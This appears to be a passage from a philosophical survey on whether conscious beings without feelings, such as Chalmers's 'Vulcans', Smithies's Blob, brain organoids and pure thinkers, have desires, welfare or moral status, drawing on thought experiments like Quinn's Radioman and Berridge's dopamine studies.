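One can also agree that nothing in a Vulcan's life is good or bad for it and still think that the Vulcan matters. In *Vulcan Interests and Moral Status*, a blog post inspired by a talk by Chalmers, Richard Chappell (2020) suggests that the absence of anything good could itself be bad for the Vulcan, compared with the life it could have had. He thinks that if we could give a Vulcan the capacity for feeling, we would have strong moral reasons to do so for its own sake. He therefore rejects affective sentientism, although he is inclined to agree that all basic goods and bads involve feeling.

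Chappell describes the Vulcan's welfare as stuck at zero, whereas a zombie has no welfare level at all. If a treatment would give the Vulcan a future worth 60 units of welfare, the Vulcan misses out on 60 units without it, even though nothing unpleasant happens to it. We might also have a reason to make a zombie conscious, but Chappell thinks this would be like our reason to create a new person with a good life, not a reason to help the zombie, because there is nobody there yet to help.

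He explains the difference by psychological continuity, the links of memory, belief and character between a person's earlier and later life. A Vulcan could be continuous in this way with the being who later feels joy, so the joy would be part of its own future. Chappell doubts that the Vulcan could fully grasp this in advance, since a being without affect may be unable to have the concept of something wonderful.

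People may also reach the Vulcan verdict because they want to protect someone who could have a much better life. Chalmers says he would certainly not choose to become a Vulcan, because a Vulcan's experience is much poorer than ours. If becoming a Vulcan would be a loss for him, it is natural to think that gaining feelings could benefit a Vulcan.

On this account, the Vulcan's goals and reasoning might also matter because they could help make the later, feeling being the same individual, even if achieving the goals did the Vulcan no good. A defender of the agency view will object that a Z-Vulcan's records of its past and plans for its future could provide the same continuity. Chappell would have to say that, without consciousness, these don't count as psychological connections.

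Affective sentientists, who say that moral status requires the capacity for affect, could accept part of the proposal. They might count a treatable Vulcan as already having that capacity, as they would a person under anaesthetic. The disagreement would then be clearer over an untreatable Vulcan. It isn't obvious that such a being is missing out on anything, any more than a stone is.

Chappell's suggestion also only partly supports Chalmers's judgment about killing. If treatment is available, killing the Vulcan deprives it of a good future. If no treatment will ever be available, its welfare would have stayed at zero, so it loses no welfare by dying. Chalmers doesn't mention any prospect of treatment, so he needs a reason that applies to Vulcans who will never feel anything.

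## Whether a being without feelings can want anything

Smithies and Chalmers agree that a Vulcan, which never feels anything, could work in its laboratory all day, every day, but they disagree about whether it would want anything. If it wants to finish its research, it may seem to lose something by dying first. Chalmers thinks Vulcans have unemotional desires. Smithies holds that a being with no capacity for pleasure or displeasure has no desires at all, so a Vulcan cannot matter because of its desires.

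### Desire as a disposition to act

Many philosophers define desire by what it leads a being to do. Robert Stalnaker (1984) defines desiring something as being disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if your beliefs were true. The condition about beliefs is needed because people sometimes act on mistaken ones. A man who wants tea might switch on an empty kettle because he believes it is full. He gets no tea, but he would have if he had been right. Stalnaker defines belief in a matching way, as a disposition to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if it and your other beliefs were true.

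Smithies calls this account of desire the motivational theory, and it doesn't mention experience. Suppose a Vulcan glaciologist drills into the ice because she believes the cores will show how much snow fell a thousand years ago. On this theory, she wants to know about the snow, and so does a Z-Vulcan who drills the same cores for the same purpose.

In his 1994 book *Mental Reality*, Galen Strawson imagines the Aldebaranians, who have no affect. They can enter states that work much like our desires. These states combine with their information about the world to make them move in "apparently goal-directed ways" (Strawson, quoted by Smithies). Strawson doubts that such states are enough for desire. He thinks the idea of desire is linked first to being pleased if something comes about, or unhappy if it doesn't, and only secondarily to action. He uses his Weather Watchers, who care about the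 weather but cannot act, to argue that desire can exist without any disposition to behave.

The Aldebaranians illustrate this view but do little to support it. If you think an Aldebaranian who walks ten miles to a well must want water, Strawson's description gives you no reason to change your mind. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, agrees with Strawson that wanting is not at its core a disposition to act, but finds little argument in Strawson's book for linking it to pleasure and displeasure instead. Smithies tries to provide that argument.

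### Radioman

He starts from a case that Warren Quinn published in 1993. Quinn imagines being in a strange state that makes him try to turn on a radio whenever he sees that it is off. He doesn't do this to hear music or news, or even to hear a noise. Philosophers call this character Radioman.

In Smithies's version of the case, Radioman's behaviour depends on what he believes, so it is not a reflex. He would leave a radio alone if he thought someone had wired it to a bomb. But he gets no pleasure from turning radios on, a silent radio doesn't bother him, and he doesn't look forward to the next one. According to the motivational theory, he wants radios to be on.

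Quinn thinks this state gives him no reason to turn on a radio, even when he would lose nothing by doing so. It may help to explain why he turns it on, but it "does not make the act sensible".

In *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, Smithies and Weiss ask what it is rational for Radioman to do given his information, not what causes him to act or what would turn out best. If you want gin and don't know that your glass contains petrol, you have a reason of this kind to drink from it, though drinking would be a bad idea. Such a reason can also be very weak, and other reasons can outweigh it. Quinn claims that Radioman doesn't have even a weak one.

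Beyond intuition, Smithies and Weiss support this verdict with a principle that you have a reason to do something only if it would be rational for you, on reflection, to believe that you have one. Suppose Radioman stops with his hand on a dial and asks himself why he is turning it. He doesn't feel like listening, he doesn't enjoy turning dials, and nobody else will benefit. The fact that he keeps doing it doesn't count in favour of doing it again. They think he can only reasonably conclude that he has no reason to go on.

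Smithies and Weiss support the principle with a case from Ned Block, in which a person with an improved form of blindsight reliably forms true beliefs about objects he does not consciously see. They think he has no reason for these beliefs unless he also has evidence that they tend to be right, because on reflection he would find nothing to support them. Readers who think reliability is enough to justify a belief will reject this verdict, and may reject the principle too.

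### The argument that motivation is not desire

The argument against the motivational theory then runs as follows:

1. If you desire something for its own sake, that desire gives you some reason to pursue it.
2. Radioman's state gives him no reason to turn on radios.
3. So Radioman doesn't desire, for its own sake, that radios be on.
4. He doesn't desire it as a means to anything else either.
5. So he doesn't desire it at all, although he is motivated to bring it about.

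The fourth step is part of the story, and the first is the most disputed. Chris Heathwood's *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons, Pleasure, and Welfare* describes a view on which our reasons always come from objective facts about what is valuable and never from our desires. If that view is correct, Radioman could want radios to be on and have no reason to turn them on, just as a person might want to count blades of grass and have no reason to do so. Quinn was sure that Radioman had no reason to turn radios on but unsure whether Radioman had a desire to.

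Smithies and Weiss defend the first step by appealing to our ordinary concept of desire. They say that we expect desires to make sense of actions as well as cause them, so a state that only causes actions shouldn't be called a desire. They also accept that a broader class of motivational states can explain the behaviour of conscious and unconscious creatures alike. The glaciologist has states of this kind. If the argument only shows that we shouldn't call them desires, it leaves open whether we would wrong her by frustrating them.

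Smithies also argues that Radioman lacks feelings of desire. When you want something for its own sake, he says, you tend to feel a desire for it when you imagine it, and this feeling is a kind of pleasure. If you walk a long way in the heat to buy beer, you take pleasure in the thought of the beer for its own sake, but not in the thought of the walk. You don't need a further reason for this pleasure, and it makes the beer seem good to you, so it gives you some reason to get it.

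Smithies concludes from this that desires and other favourable attitudes towards a thing can give you reasons to act only by disposing you to feel pleasure in that thing for its own sake. He calls this the hedonic constraint. Radioman has no such disposition towards radios, and a Vulcan has none towards anything. Smithies adds that making Radioman's motivation more complex would not give him a reason to turn radios on, even if he catalogued them and planned expeditions to find them.

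### Pleasure in the thought of a goal

Smithies argues in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire* that to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure in imagining it, or displeasure in imagining that it won't happen. On this view, you can want something even if getting it wouldn't please you. In Smithies's example, Charlotte would like to see an obscure sport called bossaball again, but would lose interest if she became certain that she would or wouldn't get the chance. News that a match was about to start wouldn't please her, though she enjoys imagining one.

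This also explains how people usually know what they want. To find out whether you want another glass of wine, you can imagine having one and notice how you feel. You don't have to infer what you want from your behaviour, as you would with someone else. Smithies thinks the motivational theory has trouble explaining this difference. But the glaciologist would not need to infer her aims from her behaviour either. She could ask herself whether the ice cores are worth drilling and learn from her answer what she is aiming at.

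In their joint paper, Smithies and Weiss had instead treated attraction as the essential feeling and distinguished it from pleasure. You might feel attracted to retirement and then find it boring, or dread a cocktail party and then enjoy it. Vulcans feel neither attraction nor pleasure, so they have no basic desires on either account.

One of Smithies's own examples may be a problem for his theory. Barbara, completely numb from depression, is watching bossaball in a bar. She asks the bartender not to change the channel, but she isn't pleased when he agrees, and she wouldn't be displeased if he refused. Smithies says she still wants to watch because she still has a disposition to feel pleased, and her depression only blocks it, just as a wine glass packed in foam is still fragile.

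Now suppose a Vulcan is sitting beside Barbara. Barbara is watching the match because she hopes to start enjoying it. A Vulcan couldn't hope for that, so suppose this one is watching because she is writing a history of the sport. Both ask the bartender to leave the match on, and neither feels anything about the answer. On Smithies's theory, if he changes the channel, he goes against what Barbara wants but not against anything the Vulcan wants. The difference depends on feelings Barbara would have if she weren't depressed. Smithies can accept this, since many of our mental states are dispositions we aren't exercising. But many people would say, without needing to know about her hidden dispositions, that the Vulcan wanted the match left on.

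### Radioman's weak reason

Chalmers is inclined to say that Radioman wants to turn on radios and has some reason to do so, though not an especially good one.

Smithies and Weiss themselves say something similar about another strange urge, Donald Davidson's example of a man with a yen to drink a can of paint. They think that, strictly speaking, the man has a reason to drink it. It sounds natural to say he has none only because his reason not to make himself sick is so much stronger. Chalmers could say that Radioman's reason is also easy to overlook.

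However, the paint drinker's reason to drink competes with a strong reason not to, whereas Quinn stipulates that turning on a radio may have no downside for Radioman. If Radioman had even a very weak reason to turn it on and nothing better to do, doing so would be sensible. Quinn denies that it is sensible, and many readers will probably agree with him.

Even if the reply succeeds, it gives little support to the view that Vulcans matter morally. Few people would think they had wronged Radioman by hiding all the radios in the house. If his state is a desire, frustrating it hardly seems to matter, and a Vulcan with only desires of this kind would have a weak moral claim on us. Chalmers needs to show that Vulcans have desires that matter more than Radioman's.

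### Judging that a goal is important

Chalmers's main reply is that a Vulcan acts because it judges that its actions will serve important ends, such as advancing science or helping its family. He thinks these judgments, and the unemotional desires that go with them, clearly give it reasons to act.

Quinn's diagnosis of Radioman supports Chalmers here, because it is about a missing thought rather than a missing feeling. In a passage that Smithies and Weiss quote, Quinn said that Radioman would have a reason only if he thought his impulse was taking him towards something good or away from something bad. The glaciologist has this kind of thought about the ice.

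Unlike Radioman, she can also find support for what she is doing when she reflects on it. She might recall that towns in the valley depend on meltwater, that the cores will help them plan for droughts, and that nobody else is collecting them. So the test Smithies and Weiss used to show that Radioman has no reason to turn on radios seems to show that she has a reason to keep drilling.

One of Smithies's two objections to Quinn's diagnosis is that a being can have reasons without making value judgments. A hungry animal has a reason to look for food, though it may have no concept of value. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to hand over Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but on one reading his sympathy for Jim gives him a good reason to help. These examples show at most that value judgments aren't necessary for having reasons, but Chalmers only needs them to be sufficient.

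Smithies's other objection is that a value judgment gives no reasons if it lacks grounds, and only passes on the reasons its grounds provide if it has them. He thinks liking can stop this regress, because you don't need grounds for liking the taste of gin.

Chalmers replies that beliefs about mathematics face the same regress. He thinks we might stop it in either case by appealing to intuitions or to the way our beliefs support one another.

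A person can have a good reason to do or believe something even if her judgment only passes on reasons that come from elsewhere. Suppose a student proves a theorem using a result she proved the day before. Her belief in the earlier result only passes on the support of its proof, but she still has an excellent reason to believe the theorem. In the same way, if the glaciologist's judgment passes on reasons that come from the needs of the towns, she still has reasons to drill.

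Smithies and Weiss come close to granting this. They say that someone who sees that another person is suffering, but has no feelings about it, may still have a reason to help, because there may be grounds, perhaps available to reason alone, for believing that relieving suffering is valuable. A Vulcan could have the same grounds. The regress argument therefore doesn't show that Vulcans have no reasons to act, and a Vulcan doctor who treats a patient is not in Radioman's position.

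But Smithies can fall back on the narrower claim that a being has welfare only if its own attitudes give it reasons, and that Vulcans have no self-interested reason to pursue their goals. The towns' needs give the glaciologist a reason to drill, but they would give the same reason to anyone who could do the work. The argument so far doesn't show that finishing the work would be good for her. The mathematical comparison doesn't help, because nobody thinks that a justified belief in a theorem makes its truth good for the believer.

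Philosophers have also objected that desires themselves only pass on the reasons they rest on, without adding anything. Tanyi (2010) examines this objection in *Sobel on Pleasure, Reason, and Desire*. David Sobel's counterexample is our likings and dislikings. If Sobel is right, liking is a special source of reasons, much as Smithies thinks, but it doesn't follow that liking is the only such source. Smithies and Weiss conclude that it is by ruling out motivational dispositions, experiences without feeling and value judgments. They hold this conclusion provisionally because they can think of no other plausible candidate.

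Shaw (2021), in *Do affective desires provide reasons for action?*, questions the positive half of their account. Shaw doubts that how an affective experience feels explains why it gives us reasons, and proposes that its function does instead. This would make it harder to exclude Vulcans and Z-Vulcans merely because they feel nothing, since we would have to ask whether a state without feeling could have the same function.

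### Affective and non-affective desire

In 1990, President George H. W. Bush said he "didn't want to, but felt I had to" agree to some demands from the Democratic leadership. Mogensen uses this remark to show that "want" has two meanings. Bush wanted to agree in the sense that he chose to and nobody forced him, but not in the sense that the prospect appealed to him.

Chalmers credits Melinda Vadas (1984) with distinguishing affective from non-affective desires, and notes that Ruth Chang (2004) also uses the distinction. You might have an affective desire to eat at a good restaurant because you expect to enjoy it. Chalmers says his own desire to advance science need not depend on any feeling, because he judges that science is important. He calls the two kinds "Humean" and "Kantian", but warns that the labels probably don't match what Hume and Kant thought. Vulcans have only non-affective desires,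 which he thinks are about as morally significant as affective ones.

Chalmers also cites Heathwood's *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (2019), which uses a similar distinction for nearly the opposite purpose. Heathwood separates being disposed, for whatever reason, to try to get something from being genuinely attracted to it. He argues that getting something makes us better off only if we are attracted to it, so on his theory a Vulcan would gain nothing from achieving its goals. Mogensen develops his own emotional condition on desire from this proposal.

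Heathwood's first category includes both Radioman and the glaciologist, since each is disposed to act. Chalmers would want to separate them, because only the glaciologist thinks what she is doing is important. This difference could matter morally even if Heathwood is right about welfare. Suppose an aide who wanted the deficit to grow had secretly ruined Bush's deal. The aide would have wronged Bush by deceiving him and thwarting his decision, even if Bush's life went no worse for it. But Bush had feelings about other things, so we can't tell from this example whether someone with no feelings could be wronged in this way.

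Smithies can describe the glaciologist without attributing any desires to her. He considers Fred Feldman's example of a follower of Kant who does his duty without pleasure. Smithies says that if the man takes no pleasure even in the thought of doing his duty, he has no desire to do it and acts only because he believes it is right. A Vulcan would live its whole life this way. Chalmers would say that the man has a non-affective desire to do his duty. They agree about what moves him to act, so their disagreement here is partly about the word "desire". They still disagree about whether frustrating an aim like his matters for the sake of a being who cannot feel anything.

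### Wanting and liking in the brain

Some philosophers have doubted that a being without feelings would do anything. Hume thought that motivation requires "passions", though he allowed that some passions are calm. Kant suggested in his lectures on metaphysics that rational beings without pleasure or displeasure would know about objects but not be moved by them. If that is right, a glaciologist without feelings would understand why ice cores were important but would not drill for them.

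Chalmers replies that we do many mundane things without any feeling about them. He also cites the neuroscientist Kent Berridge, who in 1996 distinguished the brain systems for "wanting" (motivation) from those for "liking" (affect). Chalmers argues that if each can occur without the other, it is hard to see why a being couldn't in principle have motivation but no capacity for affect.

Berridge tested the distinction by changing the amount of dopamine in rats' brains. As Smithies describes the experiments, rats injected with amphetamine to raise their dopamine ran faster towards sugary food. Rats lick their lips when they eat something they seem to enjoy, but these rats licked their lips no more than usual. Some rats with raised dopamine sought out food that made them wipe their mouths and shake their heads, which are signs of disgust.

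Lowering dopamine had the reverse effect. The rats took so little interest in food that they could starve unless someone fed them, but they still showed the usual signs of pleasure when given something sugary.

These results are good evidence that the strength of an animal's motivation can change without a matching change in its pleasure. But Berridge's experiments don't show that a being with no capacity for affect, such as a Vulcan, could be motivated, because the animals he studied had that capacity. The rats that ran faster still seemed to enjoy the sugar, and the rats that sought unpleasant food still seemed to dislike it.

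Evidence about humans is also limited. In *Pleasure and Desire*, which summarizes part of his 2025 book, Carruthers distinguishes affective desires from goals and says many philosophers confuse them. Given this distinction, a being without feelings could still have goals. But he thinks pleasure and displeasure play a part in nearly all human decisions, so such a being would have to choose between its goals in a way that people rarely if ever do.

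The rats also support Smithies more than Chalmers's use of them suggests. Smithies compares a rat that chases disgusting food to Radioman, since its motivation gives it no reason to eat. He thinks the rat probably takes no pleasure in the prospect of the food, in which case it doesn't really want the food, whatever Berridge calls its state. Chalmers can accept the comparison, because he never said that a Vulcan's goals were like the rat's urge. But then his case for the Vulcan's desires depends on its judgment that its goals are important, and the experiments didn't test whether such a judgment can motivate a creature that feels nothing.

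## Minds that only perceive or only think

Chalmers and Smithies disagree about whether a Vulcan can want anything. We can avoid this dispute by imagining conscious beings that plainly have no goals. If such a being seems to matter as much as a Vulcan, the Vulcan probably matters because it is conscious. If it doesn't, the Vulcan's goals and reasoning probably explain at least part of why the Vulcan seems to matter. Philosophers have described several such beings, some that only perceive and some that only think.

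### One experience and nothing else

Lee (2018), in *Is consciousness intrinsically valuable?*, describes the simplest of these minds. In a passage that Shepherd quotes, he imagines two worlds, each empty except for one creature. In one world, the creature's only experience is of slight brightness, which feels neither good nor bad. In the other, the creature isn't conscious. Lee thinks neither world contains anything valuable in itself, and Shepherd agrees.

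Lee asks whether consciousness is valuable for its own sake. Thomas Nagel thinks it is, claiming that if we set aside everything in experience that makes life better or worse, what remains is "emphatically positive". We can test this claim with the brightness creature, which has only what remains. Jonathan Glover, whom Lee also quotes, thinks that valuing bare consciousness has little appeal once we distinguish it from valuing higher kinds. He suspects that people find the idea attractive because they haven't made this distinction, which is much like the worry that readers value Vulcans for their reasoning rather than for their consciousness.

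Our attachment to our own consciousness is poor evidence about whether the brightness creature matters. William Seager imagines the devil offering to make you the richest and most successful person on the planet in exchange for all your experience, and he thinks accepting would be like dying. Lee replies that this shows only that some experiences are worth having. If it showed that consciousness is good in itself, the same reasoning would show that consciousness is bad in itself, since agony is an experience. Lee imagines a philosopher in Hell, where everyone feels endless pain and despair, who concludes that consciousness is bad and that zombies are lucky. We wouldn't trust that conclusion, and he asks why we should trust the opposite one when we draw it from our own more fortunate lives.

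Shelly Kagan describes a creature that occasionally experiences blue and has no other experiences. In a passage van der Deijl quotes, Kagan says that mere sentience "may not be enough" for moral status. He is more cautious than Lee, and he is addressing a different question. Lee asks what makes things better or worse, and says he is making no claims about right and wrong.

### Rich perception without thought

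Perhaps these creatures seem not to matter because they experience so little. Someone who thinks consciousness alone can make a being matter could say that the being's experience has to be rich enough, which would include Vulcans and exclude the brightness creature.

Shepherd objected to this reply that it is unclear why adding more worthless experiences to a heap should make the heap valuable. A defender might answer that ordinary heaps have no sharp threshold either, but each grain of sand makes a heap slightly bigger, while these experiences supposedly add no value. If a mind's value is the sum of the values of its experiences, a million experiences worth 0 each still add up to 0.

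The richness reply therefore needs experiences to gain value from how they combine. This is possible in principle, just as thousands of film frames in order can tell a story that no single frame tells. But a film tells a story only to viewers who remember earlier scenes and work out how they are connected. If experiences become valuable only when a mind connects them in this way, thought explains the difference rather than the number and variety of experiences.

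Shepherd tests the reply by imagining a brain organoid, a small clump of brain tissue grown from stem cells, that has developed something like a visual cortex. It also has optic cups, light-sensitive structures that develop into retinas in an embryo. This imagined organoid has vivid, intense and varied visual experiences, but it doesn't think about them, want anything or act.

Shepherd doesn't think this passive perceiver has welfare or moral status. Any interests we might ascribe to it seem to him like those of a plant. He allows that its experiences might be beautiful, though nobody else could appreciate them, and he mentions that one could say a world with such minds is better than one without consciousness. Even then, its experiences could be valuable, as a hidden valley is, without anything being good or bad for the organoid.

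Shepherd reaches about the same verdict on the brightness creature and the organoid, even though the organoid's perception is much richer. But the two verdicts aren't independent. He says that anyone who finds no value in slight brightness is under pressure to find none in the organoid, so his argument about heaps may have influenced his judgment of the organoid.

### The Blob and its thoughts

Smithies's Blob, the indifferent creature on the ocean floor, can perceive and think but cannot move itself. When it sees something red, it may think "That is red", or even "That looks red to me", so it can have thoughts about itself.

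Smithies argues that we can't benefit the Blob by moving red objects closer or harm it by taking them away, because it doesn't care where they are. He thinks destroying it wouldn't harm it either. In his view, we can damage the Blob as we can damage a plant or a machine, but we can't wrong it.

Smithies describes the Blob slightly differently in the two versions of his paper. In *Affective Consciousness and Moral Status*, he says it has no affective experience of any kind, and adds that it hasn't evaluated things and found them worthless. In *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, he says it has no feelings of pleasure or displeasure. By then he holds that every felt desire or emotion is pleasant or unpleasant, so he can treat the two Blobs as the same creature. A reader who disagrees might imagine a Blob whose longing for red things is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Both versions rule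 this out by making the Blob indifferent to everything.

Chalmers replies to the case of a simpler Blob, which has only occasional experiences of brightness. He is somewhat inclined to give it partial moral status but isn't sure. He is much more confident about blobs that can think. He says any creature that can consciously think seems to have moral status, and perhaps full moral status.

One philosopher considers two blobs that differ mainly in whether they think, and he is more confident that the thinking one has moral status. Smithies thinks neither has any moral status. Both agree that the thinking blob has no goals, so they aren't disagreeing about its goals.

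Chalmers also tries to reconcile the simple blob with Railton's resonance constraint. He suspects that a sufficiently rational blob would find its experience attractive. But a blob that could evaluate its experience would be a very different creature, and a houseplant might also find sunlight attractive if it were rational and aware. Chalmers could answer that the blob already has an experience and the houseplant has none. But that answer relies on the blob's consciousness to explain why its hypothetical preferences count, which is close to what he set out to show.

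### Weather Watchers and pure thinkers

Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers are as immobile as Blobs, but they care about the weather. One of them might hope for rain all morning and feel disappointed when the clouds break up. Smithies accepts that the apparent satisfaction or frustration of such desires can affect their welfare. So the Blob's immobility alone can't explain his verdict on it.

Chalmers's extreme Weather Watchers perceive the weather and think about it, but they have no feelings or motivation and don't act. He is inclined to say that they have moral status. He finds it less obvious that a Watcher that perceives the weather without thinking about it would have full moral status, though he thinks it may have partial status.

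Chalmers's pure thinkers, by contrast, have rich conscious thoughts, for example about mathematics and philosophy, but no sensory experience, feelings or motivation to act. He compares them to Descartes's pure intellects and to Avicenna's "flying man", a person who comes into existence suspended in the air with no sensations and is still aware that he exists. He thinks killing a pure thinker would be "a very serious wrong", comparable to killing an ordinary human.

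### A Vulcan as simple as a shrimp

We can also simplify a Vulcan without taking away its goals. In an online discussion of whether it would be right to kill a Vulcan to save a shrimp, one participant complained that people were imagining the Vulcan as a slightly altered human, when by definition it could be as simple as a shrimp, provided it was conscious and couldn't suffer. The participant thought many existing video game characters were similar, and asked whether it was wrong to kill them.

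Another participant rejected the comparison because Vulcans have goals that others can help or thwart, and it isn't clear that game characters do. If a game character were sophisticated enough to have a conscious mind and goals, this participant would accept that killing it needlessly would be wrong.

The shrimp-like Vulcan helps separate having goals from resembling a human. It might swim towards food and hide from shadows, but it has no career, family or philosophy. People who would protect a human-like Vulcan but feel nothing for this one are probably responding to something besides goals, perhaps the ability to reflect on them or the Vulcan's similarity to themselves. The comparison with game characters weakens the test, though, because most people assume game characters aren't conscious.

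### Where confidence drops

The table lists the cases roughly from the most human-like to the simplest. It includes the question each philosopher was answering, because the questions differ.

| Case | What remains | Question | Who judges | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like Vulcan | Perception, thought, goals, action | Is it wrong to kill it? | Chalmers | Yes, about as wrong as killing a human |
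| Strawson's Weather Watcher | Perception, thought, desire, feeling | Can its life go well or badly? | Smithies | Yes |
| Pure thinker | Rich thought | Is it wrong to kill it? | Chalmers | Inclined to say yes, as with a human |
| Extreme Weather Watcher | Perception and thought | Does it have moral status? | Chalmers | Inclined to say yes |
| Shrimp-like Vulcan | Perception, simple goals, action | Is it wrong to kill it? | Participants in an online discussion | Divided |
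| Thinking Blob | Perception and simple thoughts | Can its life go well or badly? | Smithies | No |
| Thinking blob | Some conscious thought | Does it have moral status? | Chalmers | Yes, perhaps full status |
| Watcher that doesn't think | Perception | Does it have moral status? | Chalmers | Perhaps partial |
| Organoid | Rich and varied vision | Does it have welfare or moral status? | Shepherd | No |
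| Simple blob | Occasional brightness | Does it have moral status? | Chalmers | Perhaps partial |
| Kagan's creature | Occasional blue | Is this enough for moral status? | Kagan | Perhaps not |
| Lee's creature | Slight brightness | Is its experience valuable in itself? | Lee and Shepherd | No |

Nobody in the table confidently gives moral status to a being that lacks both thought and motivation. Even Chalmers, the most sympathetic to such beings, says only that they may have partial status. If consciousness alone explained his verdict on Vulcans, we would expect him to be about as sure that the organoid matters as he is that a Vulcan does.

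But the verdicts don't show which lost trait was responsible. Chalmers's confidence stays high when he removes goals but keeps thought, and drops when he removes thought. Smithies admits that the moral intuition about human-like Vulcans has some force for him, but he finds it highly implausible that anything could be good or bad for a Blob, which still thinks. This suggests that something other than thought, perhaps goals or human-likeness, makes the difference for him.

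The kind of thinking may also matter. Chalmers's pure thinkers do philosophy, while the Blob does little more than notice that something looks red. To compare the two philosophers fairly, we would need Smithies's view of an indifferent Blob that works out the foundations of geometry, and Chalmers's view of a pure thinker whose only thought is that seven is odd. Chalmers's general remark about conscious thought implies that this simple thinker matters too, but his firmest verdicts are about much more sophisticated minds.

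### Can a being think without wanting to?

Pure thinkers provide the best evidence that consciousness can matter a great deal without goals, but only if they have no goals. Chalmers expects the objection that judging is a mental action, and that a pure thinker seems to want to think about mathematics. If so, it has conscious motivation and would also matter under motivational sentientism. He therefore considers a more extreme thinker with no desire to think, "just a brute disposition to think". He admits it isn't clear whether such a creature is possible.

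Thoughts can occur without our wanting them, as when an old address comes to mind while we are washing the dishes. The idea of a being whose thoughts all occur this way seems coherent, and the Blob may be such a being.

Reasoning is harder to separate from motivation. In Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, a thinker supposes that a finite list contains every prime, multiplies all the primes on it together and adds 1. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so the result must have a prime factor that isn't on the list. The thinker has to hold on to a supposition it believes may be false, see what follows, and then give it up. A thinker who forgot to add 1 would need to notice the mistake and go back.

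A thinker that does this on purpose is directing its thoughts towards an answer, so it has a goal. It is still an agent without a body or senses. Someone who thinks killing it would be terrible may think so because it is an agent with an unfinished project.

Alternatively, the steps of the proof might simply occur to it in the right order. An unconscious process could even correct the mistakes, as your brain corrects your balance while you stand. This being would experience following a proof without trying to prove anything. Such a being seems possible, but it is much less clear that killing it halfway through the proof would be comparable to killing a human, because it wouldn't be trying to reach the end and wouldn't mind whether the next line came.

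Chalmers is inclined to say that Radioman wants to turn on radios, which makes the extreme thinker harder for him to describe. If Radioman's brute disposition can be a desire, we need to know why a brute disposition to think isn't a desire to think. One answer is that Radioman uses his beliefs to choose his actions. The extreme thinker can't use its beliefs to choose its thoughts, because then it would have a goal. But this makes it more like the being to whom proofs simply occur than like a mathematician.

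Chalmers can still say that conscious thought matters even when nobody is directing it. His opponents can't refute this by pointing out that most thinkers have goals. But his firm judgment about pure thinkers gives this claim little support until we know whether the judgment also holds for pure thinkers who have no wish to think.

### Do the simpler cases bring in new confounds?

Examples that remove a Vulcan's goals and reasoning usually change other things too. The organoid is a lump of tissue in a dish, the Blob has a silly name, and Lee's creature experiences almost nothing. If people judge that one of these beings matters little, they might be responding to one of these features and not to its lack of goals and reasoning.

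Poverty of experience is the easiest factor to control for. The organoid has far more visual experience than Lee's creature, but Shepherd still finds nothing in it that matters morally. Pure thinkers have no sensory experience, and Chalmers ranks them with humans. So a lack of perceptual richness doesn't explain all the low verdicts, though the organoid's experience is still poor in that it includes no thought. Birch's white-noise animal helps with the reverse problem, because we can ask what its consciousness adds without taking away its activity. Birch doubts that its consciousness adds any moral weight.

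The organoid also has no evident self, so a reader may picture a series of images with no one to see them and conclude that nobody is there to matter. The Blob is a better case in this respect, because it can think that something looks red to it. But when Chalmers prefers thinking blobs to simple ones, we can't tell whether he is responding to their thinking or to the self it seems to reveal. A pure thinker that thought only about numbers and never about itself would help separate the two.

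An unfamiliar body may lower sympathy, but it can't be the whole explanation, because pure thinkers needn't have a body we would recognise and Chalmers still thinks killing one would be very wrong. We could instead imagine a passive perceiver with a human body, such as a woman who sits by a window and sees the street in vivid detail but has no thoughts, desires or feelings. Almost nobody would treat her like tissue in a dish. But people would probably also think of her relatives, the person she used to be and the chance that she might recover, so giving the perceiver a human body removes one confound but adds several others.

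Names and descriptions also affect how readers judge these creatures. "Vulcan" suggests a dignified scientist, while "Blob" suggests something unpleasant. If we described the Blob as a silent observer of the deep ocean, free from fear and craving, some readers would probably think better of it. That description is just as slanted, because it makes indifference sound like wisdom the creature has achieved.

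These minds are also hard to imagine accurately, and mistakes can push the verdict in either direction. A reader who tries to imagine seeing colours forever may imagine being bored, and want to rescue the organoid from boredom it can't feel. Another may imagine being absorbed in a beautiful film, which brings in pleasure. A third may fail to imagine anything and conclude that the organoid has no experience. Smithies warned readers not to include traces of feeling when they imagine a Vulcan. They need to be at least as careful here, and also to leave out interest, expectation and any sense of waiting for something.

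Philosophers often change the question when they change the case. Chalmers asks whether it would be wrong to kill a Vulcan or a pure thinker, whereas Smithies asks how we could benefit or harm a Blob. These questions can have different answers. If autonomy protects a being that has no welfare, as Mogensen suggests, killing a Vulcan could be wrong even if nothing could benefit it. Readers may therefore answer differently about the Vulcan and the Blob partly because they are answering different questions.

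A useful test is whether you should save one Vulcan or one organoid when the choice affects nobody else. This is better than asking whether we may destroy an organoid for convenience, because Smithies's point about rainforests applies to that question too. Many people who would save the Vulcan without hesitating would have trouble saying what they owed the organoid. But they still couldn't tell from this preference whether they were protecting the Vulcan's goals, its conscious thought or both.

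### Could a passive perceiver have a welfare level of zero?

Smithies and Shepherd think a passive perceiver isn't a welfare subject, because it has nothing to gain or lose. But van der Deijl holds that a being with no good or bad things in its life, which he calls a "Neutral", can still have a welfare level of zero. The difference between a Neutral and a stone is somewhat like the difference between an empty bank account and no account. The empty account still has an owner and a balance that could go up.

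Van der Deijl asks you to choose between installing a module in an unconscious robot that will make it conscious and give it mostly good experiences, and giving a Neutral a therapy that will also give it mostly good experiences. He thinks it would be unfair to create a new subject instead of helping one that already exists. You could give the therapy for the Neutral's sake, but the robot doesn't yet have "a sake". Chappell drew a similar contrast between helping a Vulcan and making a zombie conscious, but van der Deijl applies the idea to every conscious being.

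His main example is Constanze, who falls ill and is left in a conscious state whose total value for her is zero. Doctors can cure her at some cost. He thinks they would clearly wrong her if they could easily cure her and didn't, even if she had been born with the condition. He compares her with Peaks, whose wonderful and horrendous experiences exactly cancel out, say at 50 and −50. Peaks's total is also zero, but Peaks obviously matters. So a being doesn't need a positive balance to have moral status.

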